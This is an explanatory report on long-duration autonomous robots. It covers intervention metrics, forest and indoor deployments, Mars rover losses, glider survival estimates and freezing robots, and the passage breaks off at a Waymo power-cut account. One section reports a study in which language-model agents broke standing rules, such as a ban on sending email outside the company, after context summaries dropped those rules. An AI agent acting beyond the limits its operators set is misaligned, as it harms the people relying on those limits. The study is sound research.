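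Recovering speed after damage could determine whether the robot on the line survives. At 200 metres from its dock, it turns back with 30 per cent of its charge, which lasts 30 minutes at 1 per cent a minute. If damage cut its speed to 0.04 metres a second, it would need 83 minutes to get home and would run flat on the way. A search that raised its speed to 0.2 metres a second would shorten the trip to 17 minutes, and would be well worth doing even if it used one or two per cent of the battery.

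The method works without a diagnosis of the damage, which is an advantage where nobody can list the possible damage in advance. However, the repertoire must include a gait that suits the damage, and the robot must still be able to move enough to try it. The search selects gaits only for speed. A bad gait wastes a few seconds on a laboratory floor, but it could end the deployment if the robot is next to a ditch. If each trial had a 2 per cent chance of ending it, eight trials would carry a risk of about 15 per cent. A robot should therefore move away from obvious hazards before it starts searching, if it still can.

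### Learning about slow ground without collisions

Emam and colleagues tested adaptation with a safety constraint in force throughout. In one quarter of the Robotarium's floor, their software multiplied every command by 0.8, so the robots moved and turned a fifth less than the model predicted, as they might in mud.

The robots started with a large disturbance set and updated it after every 50 measurements. The robust barrier kept them apart, and none collided. The researchers examined two corners, one in the slow quarter and one outside it. At both, the artificial slowdown lay within the learned 95 per cent range. The average estimate for turning was inaccurate in the slow corner, probably because the robots had errors of their own.

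This is a better model for learning on a long deployment than a search without constraints, because the robots became less cautious only as they gathered evidence. But the test was mild. Slow ground also slows a robot heading for a collision, so a slippery patch would have been more dangerous. The slow area stayed the same throughout the run, so the robots never had to discard what they had learned.

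### Robots that repeat a task for hours

Robot foundation models are large neural networks trained on many kinds of task. The most common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Researchers usually score these models on single attempts, with a person arranging the objects before each one.

*Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) argues that single attempts don't show what happens in continuous work. Each attempt leaves the objects and the robot in slightly different positions, and small errors accumulate. The company found that models with a high success rate in single attempts could deteriorate quickly when repeating the task.

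Its protocol runs a robot for a fixed time, usually an hour, and lets it repeat the task without a fresh setup. If the robot exceeds the task's time limit or an operator has to stop it, this counts as an intervention. Someone then resets the robot and the clock keeps running. With $N$ completed tasks and $K$ interventions in $T$ seconds, the two scores are

$$\text{tasks per hour}=\frac{3600\,N}{T},\qquad \text{mean time between interventions}=\frac{T}{K}$$

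Reporting both scores makes it harder to improve one by sacrificing the other. A robot that stood still would never drop anything, but it would complete no tasks and would need an intervention whenever the limit ran out.

Tommoro tested its own model, Habilis-β, against π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a logistics task with a real humanoid:

| One hour on the real robot | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
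|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |
| Mean time between interventions | 137.4 seconds | 46.1 seconds |
| Interventions per hour (calculated) | about 26 | about 78 |

These results come from the developer, Tommoro, which also chose the task. Tommoro trained the comparison models on about ten hours of demonstrations in which people repeated the task continuously. Its own model also learned from a large collection of recordings in which people operated robots without a set goal. Tommoro's whole training recipe worked better on this task, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model itself.

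The time between interventions also penalises speed, because a faster robot makes more attempts and so has more chances to fail. In simulation, Habilis-β completed almost five times as many tasks as π0.5, but its time between interventions was only 39.2 seconds, compared with 30.5 for π0.5. Habilis-β completed about six tasks per intervention, and π0.5 about one. An owner who pays for each visit to the robot may care more about the number of tasks per intervention.

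*Habilis-β* also describes a setting that controls how strongly the instruction influences the robot's movements. Raising it often makes the robot faster and more aggressive, so the operator can trade reliability for output after deployment.

A robot that needs help 26 times an hour is still far from long-duration autonomy. It would have to run about 19,000 times longer between interventions to need help only once every 30 days.

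Physical Intelligence reported a much longer run in 2025, in which its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company trained the model partly on the robot's own attempts and on corrections from people who stepped in when it made mistakes. It says this training more than doubled output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. This is also a developer's report, and the duration alone isn't enough to calculate either of Tommoro's two scores, which also require the number of drinks and the number of times anyone helped.

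A 13-hour run is long enough to reveal faults that appear every few minutes, such as a cup that ends up slightly further from the machine after each drink, but it reveals much less about rare faults. If nobody helped the robot during the run, and the need for help arises at a constant rate, the result would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of only 4.3 hours between interventions. To show an average of at least 30 days with the same confidence, the robot would have to run for about 90 days without help.

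Ninety robots could collect three months of experience in one day. This would be a reasonable test for random faults, such as a badly placed cup, if the robots worked in varied enough conditions. But each gearbox and battery would have only one more day of wear, so the test would show almost nothing about how the robots fail after three months.

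## What long deployments have shown

A legged robot surveyed forests in Finland, Switzerland and the UK over 16 missions. It walked on its own for about 90 per cent of the mission time, but that figure overstates how close it was to working alone, because it needed a person's help about once every two and a half minutes.

### Counting the times a person has to help

The safety operator who followed the robot took control 67 times in 2.8 hours, usually for less than 20 seconds. Mattamala and colleagues say the operator mainly helped when the planning software couldn't find a path or was making little progress.

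The percentage of time a robot runs autonomously doesn't measure how often someone has to be there. A robot that works an hour a day and needs three hours of help once a month would also be autonomous about 90 per cent of the time, but its owner could live in another town. At the forest robot's rate, an hour's work a day would require about 8,600 interventions a year, so someone would have to walk behind it every day.

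The mean time between interventions captures this difference. Mattamala and colleagues calculate it for each mission as

$$\text{mean time between interventions}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the lengths of the stretches in which the robot operated autonomously. Tommoro, the company that tested robots on repeated tasks, instead divides the total time by the number of interventions. For a 21-minute mission in Finland with ten interventions, the first formula gives 100 seconds and the second gives 128.

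The result also depends on what counts as one intervention. Mattamala and colleagues merged all the safety operator's commands within a 10-second window into a single event, because operators differed in how they reacted. A wider window would have given the same robot a better score.

A mission without interventions is scored by its length, so a short one can't score high, however good the robot is. The robot completed three such missions, which scored between 432 and 462 seconds. These scores don't show how much longer it could have continued without an intervention.

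A robot's performance can look different when measured by the distance between interventions rather than the time. On a February mission in the Forest of Dean, the robot averaged 128 seconds and 66 metres between interventions. On a June mission in Wytham Woods, it averaged 102 seconds and 34 metres. The time fell by a fifth but the distance fell by almost half, because the robot moved more slowly through the summer undergrowth. Distance matters more to an owner who wants a plot surveyed, and time to one who pays someone to stand by.

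Mattamala and colleagues suggest that a robot like theirs could reliably survey up to 3 hectares on one battery charge. Their largest mission covered 0.93 hectares and needed eight interventions. At that rate, a 3-hectare survey would need about 26 interventions, so the robot would still need an operator even though the battery may well be adequate.

### Indoor robots that ran for weeks

*The STRANDS Project* measured running time more strictly about a decade ago. It put wheeled service robots in a care home in Vienna and in a security company's offices in the UK, where they patrolled, checked rooms and gave people information. Over four deployments, the robots ran for a combined 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres.

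The project's main measure was how long a robot stayed available for autonomous work. The clock reset after a failure the robot couldn't recover from, or when an expert had to step in without the robot having asked. If a robot was stuck and asked a passer-by for help, the clock kept running. This rule makes sense in a building full of people, where a nurse can easily give the robot a push, but the same robot would have scored much worse in an empty warehouse.

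A second measure was the proportion of permitted operating time that a robot spent doing tasks. As with Tommoro's tasks per hour, a robot could not score well by standing still.

The deployments averaged 26 days. The robots had flat floors, a charging dock and people nearby, which made their job much easier than surveying a wood. But they had to deal with furniture and people that moved from day to day, and to do so for weeks instead of minutes.

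Care home staff have other work besides helping the robot, so *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring staff workload, false alarms per day and the time a system takes to recover from faults. A robot that needs help twice a day may be acceptable if a carer can restart it in ten seconds, but not if each fault takes half an hour to fix.

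### How a team can be 86 per cent autonomous and 52 per cent idle

Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, rehearsed a search for lunar resources in a Swiss quarry, with one operator supervising a mixed team of robots. The operator had no direct view of the site. The robots chose among marked points of interest, travelled to them and explored or took measurements. Their reported autonomy was 86 per cent and their reported downtime 52 per cent. These figures can both be correct because of how the researchers defined them:

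| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy ratio | Autonomous work and planning, as a share of that time plus time spent on remote control and troubleshooting | 86% |
| Downtime | Idle time and planning, as a share of the mission | 52% |
| Unscheduled manual operation | Time under remote control, as a share of the mission | 8.45% |
| Operator workload | Time the operator spent monitoring, steering and troubleshooting, as a share of the mission | 78.2% |

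A robot that is planning its next task counts as autonomous in the first row and as down in the second. Planning took 38.3 per cent of the robots' time, which explains most of the apparent contradiction between the two rows. Downtime and manual operation left the robots only about 40 per cent of their time to carry out tasks on their own.

Part of the recorded downtime was an error. The software listed Husky, a wheeled robot, as planning for 80.8 per cent of the mission, although it was taking measurements for much of that time. Oberacker and colleagues give a corrected downtime of 37.8 per cent, but that average still seems to include Husky's idle time. The other three robots alone averaged about 39 per cent downtime and spent about half their time working autonomously.

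The operator was busy for most of the mission, spending 31.4 per cent of the time on remote control, 27.3 per cent on monitoring and 19.5 per cent on troubleshooting. Each robot needed only occasional attention, but one person had to attend to all four. If each extra robot needed as much remote control and troubleshooting as these did on average, the operator would not have enough time for a sixth, even if monitoring took no longer. Geology experts at a separate station also helped choose where to place the instruments, and safety staff were on site.

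The team started the campaign with five robots. Water damage disabled one of them, a scout, in the first two days. The others carried on, which supports the case for spares, but only the scout could detect rocks automatically. The team coped with its loss partly by having the operator do the extra work of marking points of interest by hand.

The researchers report a task success rate of 82.3 per cent, or 14 of 17 measurements, where success meant that the robot put its instrument in the right place. Six of those successes were Husky's X-ray measurements of the ground. The scientists could learn little from these six because the soil was so wet that about 85 per cent of each spectrum came from light elements the instrument couldn't identify.

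Husky also shows how caution can reduce performance. It had slipped on loose ground in the days before the mission, so the team gave long drives a high penalty in its planning software. Husky then chose measurement points close to its position near the simulated lander. The penalty probably reduced the risk of getting stuck, but the team didn't run Husky without it, so it's unclear how much risk the penalty avoided or how many distant measurements it prevented.

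The final mission lasted 40 minutes. It exposed faulty software, poor wireless links and an overworked operator, but it was too short to test whether the team could keep itself charged and working for a lunar day, which lasts about two weeks.

### A year without a missed survey

The ALFRED robot in Edinburgh has almost the opposite record. It completed its year of forest surveys without missing a scheduled collection, but an operator walked behind it and steered. Its wheeled base moved at a constant commanded speed, and its arm swept the sensors through fixed positions by itself. Because the base was steered, it had no autonomous stretches to average under the measures used for the forest robot. The year is evidence that the machine and its maintenance could last, but it didn't test whether the software could drive the robot through the wood alone.

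"No scheduled collection missed" is also a forgiving measure. A complete survey consisted of 33 traversals of the forest corridor and originally took one day. Around December, one of the robot's two batteries deteriorated so badly that a charge lasted only about 30 minutes, enough for five traversals, and a survey then took three days. Johnson and colleagues still completed it within the scheduled period, so the fault doesn't appear in the headline result. The winter would have looked like a failure if they had counted only surveys finished in one day.

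Johnson and colleagues restored the robot's endurance by buying a replacement battery and a portable generator. They had people on site who could see that the robot was stopping early. An unattended robot would have had to detect the loss of battery capacity itself and shorten its trips.

People also chose which weather the robot worked in. The manufacturer's manual warns against using the robot's base in rain or snow, and the team sensibly didn't run surveys in rain or strong wind, so the year of surveys didn't expose the robot to the full range of the year's weather. The robot worked on 29 days, but one that lives in the forest also has to survive the other 336, even if it is idle.

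The year provides good evidence for designing a robot that people can repair and modify. Two months into the campaign, the team replaced the arm with a cage of weights for another researcher's experiment and then changed it back. Later they switched repeatedly between the forest robot and a new version for crop rows, which took about six hours each time. The surveys continued throughout. For an owner with a workshop nearby, this flexibility may be more useful than a few extra per cent of battery life, but it would be much less useful on the Moon, far from any workshop.

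### A robot that hangs from a wire

SlothBot trades speed and freedom of movement for endurance. It hangs from a wire, so it needs no energy to stay up and can switch off while the sun recharges it. A drone has to keep its rotors turning to hover, and falls if its battery runs out.

The wire also removes many of the hazards that stopped the legged robot, since SlothBot can't sink into a bog or trip in undergrowth. But someone has to choose the trees, put up the wire and inspect it, and the robot can only visit places along it. This setup works well for tracking slow changes in temperature or carbon dioxide at one site, but not for measuring every tree in a hectare.

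Moving between wires is the risky part, because the robot has to let go of one while it takes hold of another. Notomista (2023), in *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, compares the first SlothBot with five earlier wire-crawling robots. Only SlothBot and one other could switch wires with a fail-safe design, in which a fault shouldn't make the robot fall. SlothBot weighed 1 kilogram and used seven actuators, compared with 10 kilograms and 16 actuators for the other robot, so it had less weight to move and fewer parts that could break.

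The third version of the robot has three operating states. It monitors its surroundings for a set period. If it then has enough charge, it sleeps for a set period before monitoring again. If its battery is low, it shuts down until it has recharged, giving up measurements first to save its remaining energy for restarting.

Notomista gives SlothBot the same kind of energy barrier as the robot on the line, but a violation is less serious for SlothBot. The robot on the line is stranded if its battery runs out in the shade, while SlothBot, which is solar-powered and hangs from a wire, may recover when the sun moves. Good mechanical design can make an energy constraint less critical, so the controller needs less reserve.

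Notomista's 2020 thesis shows SlothBot on trial that year in the Atlanta Botanical Garden. The robot moved along a single cable between two trees while recording environmental conditions, so the trial didn't test switching between wires. Notomista's 2023 talk describes the robot's design and operating states but gives no operating hours, faults or interventions from the garden, so it supports the reasoning behind SlothBot more than any claim about how long the robot lasts.

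SlothBot should probably be compared with a fixed sensor on the same cable, which would have no motors to wear out and would use even less energy. SlothBot's extra parts are worthwhile only if it benefits enough from taking measurements in several places or moving into sunlight. Hanging both on the cable for a year could settle this fairly cheaply.

### What one robot can't show

None of the outdoor deployments so far had a comparison group, which makes it hard to say why they went well or badly. Between their five campaigns, Mattamala and colleagues changed the robot, its laser scanner, its position-tracking software and its walking controller, and the forests and seasons changed too. They acknowledge that these changes make it difficult to claim specific achievements in autonomy. If the robot needed fewer interventions in Switzerland than in Oxford, the reason could be the new controller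 or an easier plot.

ALFRED's record can't show that the repairable design was better than a lighter, more efficient one, because Johnson and colleagues didn't build the efficient one and run it through the same winter. The efficient design might have missed three surveys, or missed none and finished each sooner.

When a safety operator steers a robot away from a thicket, nobody finds out whether it would have got stuck. A nervous operator makes a robot look less capable and more durable than it is. The number of interventions is therefore a poor estimate of how many robots an owner would lose without an operator. Most of the forest robot's interventions were for ordinary planning trouble, and without help the robot would probably have stopped unharmed in some of those cases.

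Engineers can practically compare controllers on events that happen often. Suppose they alternate two controllers on the same plot for two hours each. At the forest robot's average rate, the old controller would need about 47 interventions, and one that halved the rate would need about 24. A difference that large would probably not be due to chance. Losses are much too rare for such a short test, so engineers can measure how a constraint affects daily output long before they can measure whether it prevents losses.

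### Learned control of balloons over the Pacific

A trial with stratospheric balloons included the comparison that these deployments lacked. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used the balloons to provide internet access. They have no propellers and steer by rising or sinking into winds that blow in different directions. Pumping in air to sink uses electricity, which comes from solar panels and has to last through the night.

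In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller in simulation to keep a balloon near a ground station. Every few minutes, the controller chose whether the balloon should rise, sink or stay at the same height. They tested it for 39 days over the Pacific against StationSeeker, the controller Loon already used.

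The balloons with the learned controller spent 79 per cent of their time within 50 kilometres of the station, compared with 72 per cent for StationSeeker. They also used less power to change height, an average of 29 watts instead of 33. The lower power use matters because a controller could easily improve station-keeping by using more of the battery.

Separate limits protected the balloon's altitude, envelope pressure and battery, and could override the learned policy's commands. A safety filter around a learned walking policy divides control in the same way.

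The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can work within fixed operating limits for more than a month outside a laboratory. But all the balloons operated under such limits, so the comparison between controllers doesn't show how much the limits reduced performance. It also doesn't show that the limits prevented any losses, because 39 days is too short to compare rates of rare failures.

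Learning had also finished before the flights, so the policy responded to new winds but didn't change in the air. The Pacific trial therefore avoided the problems of safe exploration and lost plasticity described earlier, which a balloon that kept learning for months would face.

### Software agents that run for days

Some agents on long deployments are software, not robots. An agent built on a language model can write code, start experiments and read the results for days at a time. Just as a robot can run out of battery, this kind of agent can run out of budget or memory, or lose track of what it was doing.

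*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day run in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result. A person checked in once a day. The agent referred 25 questions to that person, and nine decisions were ones only the person could make. The agent used 2,215 of its permitted 3,000 hours of processor time.

The 25 referrals over the eight days when the agent ran on its own schedule average about one every eight hours. This interval isn't directly comparable with the forest robot's two and a half minutes, because the forest operator decided when to intervene, while the software agent mostly decided when to ask. If the agent doesn't notice a mistake, it doesn't ask, and the mistake doesn't affect the figure. Nijkamp and colleagues partly addressed this with 30 reviews by separate model sessions, which found seven critical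 problems. They call the run an existence proof because it was a single campaign with no comparison.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The software running the agent reset this context 47 times, replacing older text with a summary. Nijkamp and colleagues kept goals, decisions and results in files that the agent reread after every reset, so that nothing important existed only in the context.

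Summarising an agent's earlier text can remove its constraints. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents rules, such as never sending email outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules prohibited. With the full text available, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a summary replaced the earlier text, they broke the rules in 30 per cent of trials. The summaries covered the task but often left out the rule. When the software restored the original rule after each summary, violations returned to zero.

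Chen ran these tests in a simulated setting with deliberately short summaries, so the 30 per cent isn't an estimate for agents in ordinary use. The mechanism is still a serious concern for long deployments, because agents that run longer need more summaries. A robot's barrier function doesn't have this weakness, because it stays in the program however long the robot runs.

Nijkamp and colleagues saw the same difference on a small scale. One of the agent's helper programs stopped while it was supposed to be watching a running job, which could leave expensive computers idle. The first remedy was a written rule in every helper's instructions. When the problem happened again, the second was a check in the surrounding software that prevented a helper from stopping while its job was running, and the problem didn't return.

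## Records of failure, loss and excessive caution

NASA's solar-powered rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 for a planned three months of operation and about a kilometre of driving. It drove 7.7 kilometres before getting stuck in sand, and it stopped communicating after more than six years. Investigations of such losses and operators' accounts describe hazards that nobody foresaw and also deliberate risks, which are easy to mistake for design errors.

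### A rover without a winter slope

Spirit depended on sunlight in winter, when the Sun stays in the northern sky, so the team drove the rover onto north-facing slopes to tilt its solar panels towards the Sun. At Spirit's latitude, about 15 degrees south, the midwinter Sun is about 40 degrees from overhead at noon. Ignoring dust and scattered light, panels tilted 10 degrees north catch about 13 per cent more sunlight at that time than level ones, and panels tilted 9 degrees south catch 14 per cent less.

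A failing wheel made those slopes harder to reach. According to the PDS Rings Node, a NASA archive, Spirit's right-front wheel began to show signs of aging at six times its design life, so planners drove the rover backwards on the other five wheels and saved the sixth for difficult ground. The wheel stopped working in March 2006, and Spirit dragged it from then on. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) attributes the failure to damage in a motor circuit.

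Driving on five wheels kept Spirit exploring for three more years. In *A Heartfelt Goodbye to a Spirited Mars Rover*, a letter to his team, project manager Callas (2011) credits the wheel failure with one of the mission's most significant discoveries. But Spirit could no longer climb as well. Even with six working wheels, sandy slopes of as little as 10 degrees could stop it, according to *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*. Dust also built up on the panels, so a good tilt mattered more each winter. Callas writes that the dust and the failed wheel left Spirit with no options for surviving a fourth winter. In barrier-function terms, no available action satisfied the energy constraint.

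The team responded by taking more risk. They headed for valuable scientific sites to the south, found two routes impassable and took the third, which Callas calls the longest and most risky. In spring 2009 Spirit's wheels broke through a crust into soft sand that nobody had seen. In *NASA's Spirit Rover Completes Mission on Mars*, JPL, which ran the rovers, quotes Callas as saying that the job was "to wear these rovers out exploring". This fits the earlier calculation in which a robot should speed up when it has little future output left to lose. A rule strict enough to avoid the hidden sand would also have kept Spirit away from those scientific sites.

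The team rehearsed an escape with a test rover in a sandbox. A second wheel failed in November 2009. JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) describes how the right-front wheel, which had not turned for more than three years, turned apparently normally for most of a drive in December and then stopped again. The rover made its best progress in January, but winter was approaching and it would soon have too little power to drive. JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* explains that the team decided to use the last drives to improve the rover's tilt instead of trying to escape, because a few degrees might let it communicate every few days through the winter. Spirit was leaning about nine degrees south, the wrong way, according to National Geographic (2010).

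Spirit last communicated on 22 March 2010. NASA sent more than 1,400 commands and received no answer. The *Mars Exploration Rover Spirit End of Mission Report* (Callas, 2015) concludes that the conditions of its fourth winter disabled the rover. This is probably right, but nobody could inspect the rover to confirm it.

### A storm that outlasted the batteries

Spirit's twin, Opportunity, was also planned to last 90 days but worked for more than 14 years. On 1 June 2018 its solar panels were producing about 645 watt-hours a day. A week later, a dust storm was spreading over the planet, and The Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report* describes the rover's power supply at that point as life-threateningly low.

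Scientists measure the dust by its optical depth, $\tau$. With the Sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is

$$e^{-\tau}$$

At Opportunity's site, the atmosphere's optical depth, $\tau$, is usually about 0.5, which lets through 61 per cent of direct sunlight. In a 2007 storm that the rover survived, $\tau$ rose to about 5.5, which lets through 0.4 per cent. On 10 June 2018 it was 10.8, which lets through 0.002 per cent. The panels also collect light that the dust scatters, so they lost less power than these figures suggest. According to JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018), the batteries could start to recharge when $\tau$ fell below 2.

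Two survival constraints now conflicted, because the electronics and batteries had to stay warm but the heaters drained the charge the rover needed to wake up. The team suspended science and cut power use to a minimum, as it had in 2007. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) explains that if the battery fell below 24 volts, the rover would automatically switch off everything except a clock, which would wake the computer from time to time to check the power. This state would protect the rover only if the clock kept time, the batteries survived the wait and the sunlight returned.

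In August 2018 the engineers had reason to hope that Opportunity would recover, because its batteries had been in good condition, summer was near at the site, and airborne dust keeps the ground warmer. Nelson, Sridhar and colleagues (2020), in *MER Opportunity dust-storm recovery operations and implications for future Mars surface missions*, report more than a thousand commands over eight months, but the rover never answered. NASA ended the mission in February 2019, and team members thought that the loss of power had caused a series of faults, according to *Mars Dust Storm 2018*.

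A more cautious controller would hardly have helped Opportunity. The rover couldn't drive out of a storm that encircled the planet, and the skies had cleared considerably only by mid-September, about 95 days after the last contact. To survive that long on even a tenth of the energy it produced each day in early June, it would have had to store about 6.1 kilowatt-hours, or nine and a half days of full production. Curiosity, a larger rover with a nuclear power source, went on studying the same storm from another crater. But equipping a rover meant to last 90 days for the worst storm in 14 years would have looked wasteful in 2003, which is the argument for machines that are "just reliable enough".

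### Curiosity's wheels

Curiosity landed in 2012, and in 2013 its team found holes and tears spreading through its thin aluminium wheels faster than expected. The designers had underestimated the damage from sharp rocks fixed in the ground, which don't shift under a wheel. The rover had no limit on the load at each point of contact.

Part of that load came from the rover's own motors. A wheel climbing over a rock travels further than a wheel on flat ground. If all six wheels turn at the same rate, the others push the climbing wheel against the rock. In 2017 NASA uploaded software to the rover that reduces these forces by adjusting the speed of each wheel to the terrain. The drivers had already begun to choose gentler routes, photograph the wheels regularly and sometimes drive in reverse.

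Detours and inspections take time away from the rover's science, but the wheels carried it for more than another decade. Avoiding one hazard could mean accepting another. In February 2014 the drivers crossed a sand dune about a metre high to reach gentler ground, although soft sand had ended Spirit's travels.

### Ingenuity's last three flights

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled to Mars with the rover Perseverance, was planned as a demonstration of up to five flights in 30 days, but it made 72 in almost three years. It estimated its speed by tracking pebbles and other features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its designers had assumed the ground would be flat and have plenty of texture.

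On 22 December 2023, Ingenuity's Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of relatively featureless terrain the helicopter had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Engineers told SpaceNews that the navigation system was starting to have difficulty, but still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, the navigation problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for and therefore with 25 times the sideways energy, but it appeared undamaged.

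Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the camera could no longer find enough features to track. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely sequence of events. The helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple at high sideways speed, which made it pitch and roll suddenly. The forces snapped all four blades about a third of the way from the tip. The resulting vibration tore off the rest of one blade, and the surge in power demand cut communications.

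The missing constraint was that the helicopter had to be able to measure its speed. Even with a full battery and sound motors, it was safe only over ground with enough texture for that measurement. Landing was its only fallback, and a safe landing required the same measurement that had failed. After Flight 71 it was already standing among the ripples, so only staying grounded for good would certainly have prevented another bad landing.

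Investigators first suspected that the helicopter's blades had struck the ground in the crash, but later concluded that bending forces had snapped them, because the breaks were similar. They still can't rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 broke the blades just before touchdown. Their recommendations include navigation that can handle terrain with few visible features and better handling of data when something goes wrong. The electronics, battery and sensors survived, and the grounded helicopter went on to record the weather.

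### Estimating survival from missions that ended safely

Too few rovers have been lost on Mars to give a useful loss rate. Spirit and Opportunity operated for a total of about 20.6 years before their last contacts. If both rovers had the same constant hazard rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean lifetime would run from under 4 years to about 85 years.

Underwater vehicles such as ocean gliders provide more cases. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel, so it can stay at sea for months on little power. Most gliders come back, and their records are censored, meaning that they don't show how long the glider would have lasted. A glider recovered on day 30 might have been lost on day 31 or lasted another year.

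The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which uses each mission for as long as it lasted:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated chance of surviving to time $t$, $d_i$ is the number of losses at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of vehicles still operating just before then. Suppose an owner launches ten gliders. One disappears on day 20, the crew recovers four on day 30, and another disappears on day 60. The estimated chance of surviving 60 days is $(1-\tfrac1{10})(1-\tfrac15)=0.72$. Counting all the recovered gliders as 60-day survivors would give 0.80, and leaving them out would give 0.67. The standard error is about 0.18, so ten missions give only a rough idea of the risk.

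The estimator assumes that recovery is unrelated to the risk of loss. In practice, a crew that sees a leak warning will fetch the glider early. This removes the gliders most likely to fail, so the survival estimate for the others comes out too high. The estimate also depends on how failure is defined, since an owner may count a mission that ends early as a failure even if the glider is recovered. Mario Brito, David Smeed and Gwyn Griffiths applied survival analysis of this kind in 2014 to gliders run by European laboratories. A designer of survival constraints needs both the rate of early return and the rate of loss, because they measure different things.

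#### Asking experts about the ice

A vehicle under an ice shelf hundreds of metres thick can't surface for help. Owners have run too few of these missions to estimate the risk from losses alone. The British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf in 2005. Before its successor, Autosub3, went under the Pine Island Glacier in 2009, Brito, Griffiths and Peter Challenor asked eight experts to estimate the probability that each of 63 faults and incidents in the vehicle's history would lead to a loss if it happened again.

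A fault can then count as a fraction of a loss in the survival formula, with the probability $p_i$ that it causes a loss replacing $d_i$, and distance replacing time. Suppose one of the 20 missions that reached 30 kilometres had a fault there. If experts think such a fault would cause a loss under ice one time in five, the survival estimate is multiplied by $1-0.2/20=0.99$. In open water, where the vehicle could float up and call for help, they might put the risk at one in a hundred, and the fault would hardly change the estimate.

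The experts' answers then have to be combined into one number. A linear pool takes their average, possibly with more weight on some experts. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives a lone high estimate less influence. If three experts put the probability of loss at 1, 1 and 40 per cent, the linear pool gives 14 per cent and the logarithmic pool about 4. Over 20 such faults, the chance of survival would be about 5 per cent with the linear pool and 45 per cent with the logarithmic pool. The expert who said 40 per cent may have misunderstood the fault or may be the only one who understood it, so it's worth asking the experts for their reasons before averaging.

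Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the glacier, but one safe campaign is weak evidence that the survival estimates were accurate. A safe return would be only 1.5 times as likely if the true chance of surviving the campaign were 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent. The estimates also apply to the vehicle as it was when the faults occurred, and engineers repair faults before the next mission. A proper test would compare forecasts with losses over many campaigns whose owners recorded their estimates beforehand.

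### What loss records leave out

Losses of famous machines are investigated, but a company that loses a survey drone in a lake may tell only its insurer, because it has commercial reasons not to publish. Published losses therefore overrepresent unusual accidents. Owners also rarely publish operating hours, which are needed to calculate a loss rate.

The recorded cause also depends on how far back the investigator traces the failure. An investigator could attribute Spirit's loss to cold, lack of power, poor tilt, soft sand or a worn-out wheel. A designer might respond to "lack of power" by adding batteries or to "worn-out wheel" by fitting a better motor, and either change might have saved the rover.

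Judging a safety rule fairly means counting the successful trips it would have prevented as well as the losses it would have avoided. In hindsight, Flight 72 makes a rule against flying over featureless sand look obvious. But Callas writes that nobody had designed Spirit for climbing, so a strict rule against leaving the conditions the designers had planned for would also have kept it out of the Columbia Hills, where he says it found its first evidence of rocks altered by water.

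Records of excessive caution are scarcer still, because the owner of an overcautious robot may simply stop using it.

### Robots that judge every path unsafe

A robot moving through a crowd has to predict where people will go, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. If it must avoid every place a person might be, it may find no path and stop, even with plenty of room to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010.

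Suppose a robot travels along a corridor 4 metres wide, and someone walks towards it down the middle. The robot predicts that after $t$ seconds the person will be within $0.4t$ metres of the centre line, with 95 per cent confidence. Its own centre must stay 0.6 metres beyond that range and 0.3 metres from the wall. A safe path past the person therefore exists only if

$$0.4\,t+0.6\ \le\ 1.7$$

which means $t\le 2.75$ seconds. If the two approach each other at 2 metres a second, the robot rejects every plan to pass when the person is more than 5.5 metres away. With one walker, it can wait until the person is close and the prediction is sharper. In a busy corridor there is always another walker behind, so the robot may never move.

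Trautman and Krause argued that robots get stuck in dense crowds mainly because their planners do not predict how people will respond to the robot's own movement. Even if a robot knows exactly where everyone would walk in its absence, the gaps may be too narrow for it. People get through because they make room for each other.

In later trials with Jeremy Ma and Richard Murray, they drove a robot through a university cafeteria 488 times. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one. Excessive caution in choosing paths can be dangerous as well as slow, probably because people find it hard to avoid a robot that stops or swerves suddenly. But the cooperative planner relies on people seeing the robot and giving way. A child or someone looking at a phone may not, so the robot still needs a separate rule for stopping in time.

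### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

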